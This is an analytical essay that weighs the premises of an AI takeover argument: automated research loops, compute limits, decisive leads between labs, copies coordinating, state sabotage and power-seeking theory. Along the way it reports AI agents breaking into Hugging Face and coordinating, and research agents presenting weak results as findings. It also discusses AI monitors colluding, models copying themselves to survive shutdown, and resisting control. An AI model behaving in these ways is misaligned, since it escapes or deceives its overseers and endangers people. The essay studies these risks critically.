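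On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been rising. The average is consistent with productivity having been only 1.5 times its original level with six points still to go, then rising to four times the original level. In that case, each of the last six points would have raised productivity by about 18%.

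The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of annual growth in software efficiency that range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training in the largest models, to tenfold, for all kinds of software improvement. With their other assumptions unchanged, the lower estimate would raise the threshold to about 18% per point and the higher one would reduce it to about 7%. At 7%, the fourfold figure would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if it were correct. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak seems plausible to me, mostly because 9% is such a generous estimate, but the margin is small given how poor the data are.

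This threshold fits the condition that r must be greater than 1. Once AI does all the research, a 15% gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run 15% more AI researchers, provided AI needs less compute to run as well as to train. One more index point then provides the required 15% increase, and the loop is exactly on the threshold when r = 1. So full automation would be enough for acceleration if r were 1.2, but not if it were 0.8.

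### Two conditions instead of one

The Jones model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. These definitions are slightly unusual, since an AI that writes better code with the same amount of computing counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

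Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. His tenfold limit for a process that is nine-tenths automated assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's main assumption, which lets tasks partly make up for each other, would raise the limit to about 370-fold but not remove it.

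If only capability improves, the same computing has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both values must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency by dividing growth in software efficiency by growth in research staff, and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating returns for capability takes more steps, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than additional computing. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of longer tasks, using 96 tasks that METR paid people to complete. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon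 automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence, which is weak and mostly historical.

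A better-supported result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. But the central estimate of 1.07 depends heavily on how Tadepalli combined four sources. Three of them imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 a year, while the fourth implies growth of only about 9%. Dropping the fourth and dividing its weight between the two other training-based sources would raise the estimated efficiency returns to about 1.2. Counting the computing used for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to about 0.8.

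The capability estimate has a larger margin but less direct evidence. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and these 15 determine the estimate of how much work is in long tasks. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which real research often lacks. AI could therefore be automating tasks like METR's quickly while making much less progress on other research work.

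### Why the answers differ

The three 2026 papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Chan and colleagues considered what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop today. Both could be right, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and strong enough later. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, so its result depends on how quickly the remaining human work shrinks.

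They also use "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, and call anything less dramatic a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli applies the term to any self-sustaining acceleration driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues define it only by speed.

Progress can meet one of these definitions and fall far short of another. With returns of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for the weaker condition, the worked example accelerates forever. But it takes almost seven years for efficiency to grow ten times as fast as at the start, by which time software would have to be about 2 million billion times more efficient. Acceleration that slow would meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion without compressing years of progress into months.

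Progress could also speed up sharply without sustaining itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. If λ were 0.5, a thousand times as much research effort would make progress about 32 times faster, as long as experiments could keep up. That would be an explosion in their sense even if r were below 1 and progress later slowed down. The returns to research therefore matter much more for how long an acceleration lasts than for how large the initial jump is.

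### Progress that stays within AI research

An acceleration might also stop early because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient makes training about 1.8 times more efficient overall, and making it 100 times more efficient raises this only to 1.98. The total gain stays below twofold unless the other process improves too.

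Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, the program's efficiency on that chip can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, such as designing a new kind of model.

Even an acceleration that lasts may not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the software loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities advanced slowly, perhaps because there wasn't enough data to train them. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

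This matters for the takeover argument because there is no quick automatic test for many of the skills a takeover might require, such as winning over a suspicious official, running an organisation for a year or keeping a damaged power station working. Chan and colleagues similarly expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly real-world feedback.

The division between narrow and general improvement isn't sharp, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve its broader skills. Some skills that would help in a takeover are also fairly easy to test, especially breaking into computers. Chan and colleagues name cyber operations as an area where AI could become superhuman long before it is superhuman in general. A narrow acceleration could therefore produce an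 AI that is exceptionally good at hacking but no better than existing systems at getting people to obey it.

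## Chips, experiments and human work as limits on the loop

Tadepalli's simulations counted the computing that runs AI researchers, but left out a possible shortage of the computing those researchers would need to train models and test ideas. Davidson told Transformer in 2025 that limited computing was the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion. Premise 3 of the takeover argument is that the loop gets past this limit, as well as the limits set by training time and by research tasks that AI can't yet do.

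Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A million AI researchers might have far more ideas than today's human staff, but with the same chips they couldn't test many more of them.

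Training a large model can also take months. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many AI researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries may depend on earlier ones. If each model needed a three-month training run before it could help build the next, there could be only four generations a year. Software efficiency has recently tripled about once a year. At ten times that pace, it would triple ten times a year, so each generation would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last.

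The remaining human work can also slow the whole loop. At Anthropic, human code review has become the slowest step as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thorstad described this kind of bottleneck, and programmers know the arithmetic behind it as Amdahl's law.

### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips. If the researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, the laboratory will get much more research done. But if each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing to do anything useful, most of them will have to wait for chips.

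Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase its computing per researcher by σ%. A common formula for research effort, giving chips (K) and labour (L) equal weight, is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes R = √(KL). The table applies the formula to a laboratory whose stock of chips never changes.

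| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.893 | 2.9 times | 16 times | About 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes, and adding researchers keeps raising output. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of chips limits output, though that limit can be very high. At 0.893, the loop would eventually reach the limit, but perhaps only after research effort had grown a few hundredfold.

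### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

Their first specification measures chips by raw computing power. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and chips are good substitutes, and a software-only explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

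The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so it replaces raw computing with the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

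The answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that one near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as its price fell, which is what we would expect if it could replace staff. They also spent a growing share on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which is what we would expect if they couldn't manage without them.

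The second estimate has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-full-size experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Epoch AI's figure of 90% for experiments is also hard to reconcile with one-third, unless the two sources define research computing very differently.

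The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, which seems generous because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the dividing line of 1, although the new estimate's margin of error includes values slightly above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

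Better records from the same period might not settle the matter, because staff and chips have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two to three times a year in the staff of leading laboratories, and of about 3.3 times a year in the world's AI chips. A software intelligence explosion, however, requires research labour to multiply while chips stay fixed.

Even a moderate shortage could prevent self-sustaining acceleration. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ is 1 and computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With ten times as many researchers, research effort would then rise only 2.2-fold, and the effective value of r would be a third of the original estimate. Their central estimate of r for language models would drop to 0.63, and the top of its range to 1.07.

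### Ways round the shortage

The most obvious way around this limit is to run smaller experiments. If a laboratory could predict how a method would work at full size from a model a thousandth as large, it could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed advantage wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. It would raise the limit once, and AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones to raise it further.

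Small experiments may also miss some of the best methods. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping once models stopped getting larger. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without growth, though nobody knows how many exist.

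Davidson suggested to Transformer that AI could instead make the software more efficient, so that each experiment needs less computing. But the same improvement also makes the largest models better. If useful experiments have to scale up with those models, Whitfill and Wu's second specification implies that the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

AI might also waste fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better choices would get more out of the same chips, but if one experiment in ten is useful today, even perfect judgement could raise the yield at most tenfold.

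Long training runs are easier to avoid, because developers can improve a system without retraining its model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found a great deal of work on improving systems while they are in use. Much of it concerns the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and memory around a model. A system can change its harness in minutes, but it needs a reliable way to tell whether the change helped. The survey also found that self-improvement works best where a proof checker or test can verify the result, and that models left to judge their own reasoning sometimes make their answers worse.

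Developers can buy more chips, but the loop then has to wait for manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks energy or chip shortages are unlikely to cause a stall because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. Those trends are weak evidence about a software-only loop because the supply of chips grew rapidly in the years they cover.

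### Automation inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

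These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the same were true of the whole 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The real gain depends on how long people spend giving instructions, checking results and waiting for experiments.

Supervision is already fairly thin in places. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50. Closer human checking might catch more problems, but it would slow the work.

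In a September post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures the growth in OpenAI's use of AI, but not the resulting benefit.

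Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a more independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

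Both reviews were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first proposed directions resembled the human authors'. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When they asked other AI systems for criticism, those systems identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

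A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may not hold for long.

The rejections are compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because much of a laboratory's work is engineering tasks that somebody has already defined, and the agents could do those. They failed at deciding what would count as a good answer and when to start again. This suggests that premise 1, that AI can do AI research as well as people, was still false in mid-2026 for at least some open-ended research. The software loop could already be speeding up the more routine parts of the research.

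### Researchers' disagreement

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

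The sample can't show what the field as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published or attended workshops on related subjects, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the rapid growth in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave, one of which concerns chips. Ten participants said companies would have to choose between selling access to their AI and using the same computing power for their own research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for AI research to themselves, which would make progress harder for outsiders to follow.

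### What independent measurement would need

Every figure above for automation inside Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the company concerned. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work in its index, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records, so a model may have helped assess its own progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reasonably argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies, but outsiders could collect that evidence.

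To check the index, outside evaluators would need to choose their own sample of the original records and have people, or another developer's models, rate it. They would also need to fix the weight of each kind of task in advance. Otherwise the percentage could rise only because agents were doing many easy tasks that nobody had bothered with before. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own staff.

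Even a perfect index wouldn't show whether chips are a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives its teams different amounts of research labour and computing, then compares their progress. More cheaply, companies could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones, but a full test needs as much computing as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

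Some of the missing data would be much cheaper to provide. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend on running AI for research, and few reliable figures for the computing used to build models released since 2024. The shortage of computing figures makes it hard to tell how fast software efficiency is improving. In Tadepalli's model, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

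## Whether one system would outrun all the others

Even if the loop gets past the shortage of chips and the need for human work, several laboratories would probably be running it, so a system that tried to seize control would face others of roughly its own ability, some of them working for its opponents. A power company could use one to watch for intruders, and an army could use one to check that orders are genuine. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Unless the rival systems join the attack, takeover stories therefore depend on premise 4, that one system or group of copies gets far ahead.

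### How large a lead has to be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to enable "complete world domination". Whoever has this ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

It is hard to say how large an advantage this takes. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, considers a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even if the team became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only about an eighth of what the world did then. One reader replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everybody, because it could steal, or concentrate on overpowering the armies that mattered. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought other people were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it take theirs. He took one exception seriously, a sudden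 change in which resources matter. If AI research ability unexpectedly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to both conquests, so these are poor examples of conquest by technology alone. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, pointed out in the same discussion that an AI could find human allies too.

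In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first developer of human-level AI could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, the others could resist it together and perhaps catch up.

### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI system would outrun all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the last missing piece of general intelligence, improve its system in private, and pull away before anyone else could respond. Part of his evidence, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, was that humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more. This suggested to him that a mind suddenly becomes much more powerful once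 it passes some threshold.

Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which people in different places make and then sell or copy. A project that cut itself off would have to match the inventiveness of the entire economy. He also thought that intelligence consists largely of knowing many useful things, and that no small team could collect them all.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later scored both men's incidental predictions and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Those predictions concern the years before superintelligence, so they can't settle the main question. The AI industry depends on outside chips, paying customers and other people's research, much as Hanson would have expected. But developers rarely build a new model from parts of a rival's, which they might do if AI progress worked like trade in components.

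Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued, roughly, that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so people would use it, and the world would have changed a lot by the time the better one arrived. With many developers looking for improvements, a single project should find few big ones left. The chimpanzee example didn't persuade him, because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers are deliberately working towards it.

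Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports this forecast along with his estimate of a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. His expected takeoff is "slow" only by comparison, since doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%. A one-year doubling before about 2030 would probably prove him wrong, because so little time is left for a four-year doubling to come first. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano relied on investors to find each profitable step early, and that they often fail to.

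Gradual progress across the world could still leave one country dominant. Christiano himself thought a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, though he was much more sceptical that a company could do the same.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a company might also gain a decisive advantage. He reasoned that once the Industrial Revolution had begun, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for world domination. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and companies often have leads that long.

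In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later retracted the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars speed up along the same slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. If nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents published work, from which a leading company might get nine-tenths of its new ideas. Kokotajlo still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did something like 30% of the important research itself.

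Suppose two AI laboratories improve their systems at today's pace, one four months behind the other. Each speeds up tenfold when its AI becomes good enough to take over the research. In its first four months at the new speed, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress, while the follower makes four and reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. The gap is now 40 months of ordinary progress. If the follower could never accelerate, the gap would keep growing by nine months every month and reach 112 months a year after the leader sped up.

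But if the follower does accelerate and retraces the leader's path four months later, the gap from then on is the progress the leader has made in the last four months. The table shows this gap, in months of progress at today's pace, for a leader whose speed stays at ten times normal, one whose speed halves every four months until it is back to normal, and one whose speed keeps doubling.

| Months since the leader accelerated | Speed stays the same | Speed halves | Speed doubles |
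|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 12 | 40 | 10 | 160 |
| 16 | 40 | 5 | 320 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 640 |

Which column applies depends mostly on the returns to research. The gap closes if they are below 1 and widens if they are above 1. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI does all the research, any gap "could only grow", making even a small lead insurmountable. This is true in the last column, but it requires returns to stay high throughout the race and the follower to learn nothing from the leader.

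The follower is never more than four months behind in time, even in the last column, so the leader would have to use its advantage before the follower reached a level good enough for defence. The danger remains even with diminishing returns. In the column where speed halves, the leader is at least 20 months of progress ahead for about six months, which could be long enough if a takeover can be quick.

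### How large the leads are now

AI improves a lot in forty months. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and GPT-5.5, released 37 months later, scores 158. Relying on GPT-4 to guard a network against GPT-5.5 would be foolish.

The four-month starting lead is realistic too. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the lag looks longer when measured by the time needed to gain the next 8 points.

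General ability may not be the right thing to measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the lag in cyber capabilities, the skills a defender would most need. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. At ten times normal speed, seven months would bring almost six years of normal progress.

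The gaps between the leading models are shorter. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024. Some of those changes may be a company's new model overtaking its older one. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If progress were ten times faster, seven weeks would bring as much progress as 16 months at the ordinary speed.

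All this seems to count against premise 4, at least as a description of the present. But nobody has yet had a tenfold acceleration, and Epoch can't score systems that companies keep private. A leader that held back its best system might be much further ahead than anyone outside could tell.

### Copying, theft and leaks

Followers can catch up without making the discoveries themselves by reading published papers, hiring the leader's staff, or using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation stops working if the leader no longer lets outsiders use its best system. But the leader then loses sales, and Kokotajlo notes that a company which keeps its discoveries to itself may lose to rivals that sell theirs. He also lists advantages of being ahead, such as attracting talent and money or lobbying for rules that keep competitors out.

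A rival could close the gap in a day by stealing the leader's model, because a trained model is a set of files, and whoever copies them gets the result of all the leader's research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete for it unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. A thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and the copy soon falls behind. If the leader is progressing at ten times the normal rate, a two-month-old copy is 20 months of ordinary progress out of date.

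Spies would therefore have to get faster too. A reader of Kokotajlo's retraction suggested that they might not, because leaks depend on people and institutions, which AI may speed up much less than research. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

### Would the copies act as one?

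Suppose a rival steals the leader's model and uses it to guard a power grid. If the original then attacks the grid, the copy might defend it or help with the attack. In takeover stories, thousands of copies often act as a single agent, usually with no reason given.

Copies of a model might work together because they start with the same dispositions, so if training has given one of them a dangerous aim, the others probably have it too. They can also predict one another unusually well. Human conspirators have to guess whether the others will back out, but a copy can consider what it would do in their place, and two copies with the same information will often reach the same decision. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did coordinate.

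But copies with the same kind of aim can still have conflicting goals. If training has made each copy aim to complete its own task, a copy assigned to guard the grid has a reason to stop a copy that is attacking it. Copies will also have received different instructions and information. A copy invited to revolt can't easily tell whether the invitation comes from another copy or from a developer testing its loyalty. The OpenAI agents were all working on cyber evaluations, so their cooperation is weak evidence that copies with conflicting tasks would cooperate.

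I think it is fairly reasonable to assume that copies of an AI will act as a single agent if they share a goal and can communicate freely. That assumption is much less reliable for copies assigned to monitor the others, and a takeover would require the monitors' cooperation.

Using different models as guards avoids part of the problem. In a 2007 talk quoted in Katja Grace's discussion, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a large population of AIs and people living under a common constitution. AIs would monitor other AIs, since people would be too slow, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules. This works only if the AIs don't prefer to make a deal among themselves. Kokotajlo takes that possibility seriously and compares it to a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to join together and replace the people in charge.

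### Sabotage by rival states

Governments might act before they know whether a gap will close. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving a rival dominance. They might begin with covert cyber attacks on its training runs, then bomb its data centres if those attacks failed. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If this is right, premise 4 could fail even with very high returns to research, because rivals would hold the leader back.

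Chan and colleagues also think that the prospect of a decisive lead could itself provoke conflict, and want governments to clarify how deterrence would apply so that nobody escalates by surprise. But deterrence depends on a rival noticing the project in time. An explosion driven by software alone needs no new buildings for a rival to spot, and in the worked example the gap grows tenfold in four months. Poor information could also lead a government to attack a project that was nowhere near success. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, since the victim could keep copies of its models elsewhere and protect its next data centre better.

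The larger objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and think it especially likely if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. They don't rule out deterrence if governments design it carefully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects the danger of war to the idea, which goes back to Thucydides, that states fight when they fear a rival is about to overtake them.

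The leader could instead promise rivals a share of the power and benefits, to give them less reason to attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests this as a way to preserve a lead long enough to slow down safely, but concedes that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

Deterrence and promises are meant for governments, which can lose cities in a war and can sign treaties. They could persuade a state to stop its own project. An attack on a data centre would do much less harm to an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

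## Why a capable system would seek control

Premise 5 of the takeover argument is that the system has aims that control would serve, and that it acts on them. In the argument, these aims are its reason for actions such as copying itself to another data centre. Supporters of the premise usually argue that control would be an instrumental goal, meaning that the system would seek it as a means to other aims and wouldn't have to value power for its own sake.

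### Means to almost any end

In 2008, Omohundro predicted that without special precautions a general AI would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". He thought this would follow from having goals at all, even if no programmer had intended it. Loosemore quotes the passage in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

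In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might turn the whole planet and everyone on it into computers to work on the proof.

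Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the reasoning with explorers who find a huge structure of pipes and high-voltage cables on a distant planet. They can't tell whether its builders wanted cars or computers, but they can guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because pipes and cables are useful for making many things.

Instrumental convergence doesn't rule out that a very intelligent machine might realise that harming people is wrong and drop any aim that required it. Bostrom's answer was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final aim. But the thesis doesn't show how likely any combination is, just as the fact that a chess champion could be a murderer doesn't show how dangerous chess champions usually are.

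### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether instrumental convergence could be proved mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step. They define the power of a state s as

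POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts the total into a per-step average.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state with no way out has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With 99 states to choose from, its power is 0.99.

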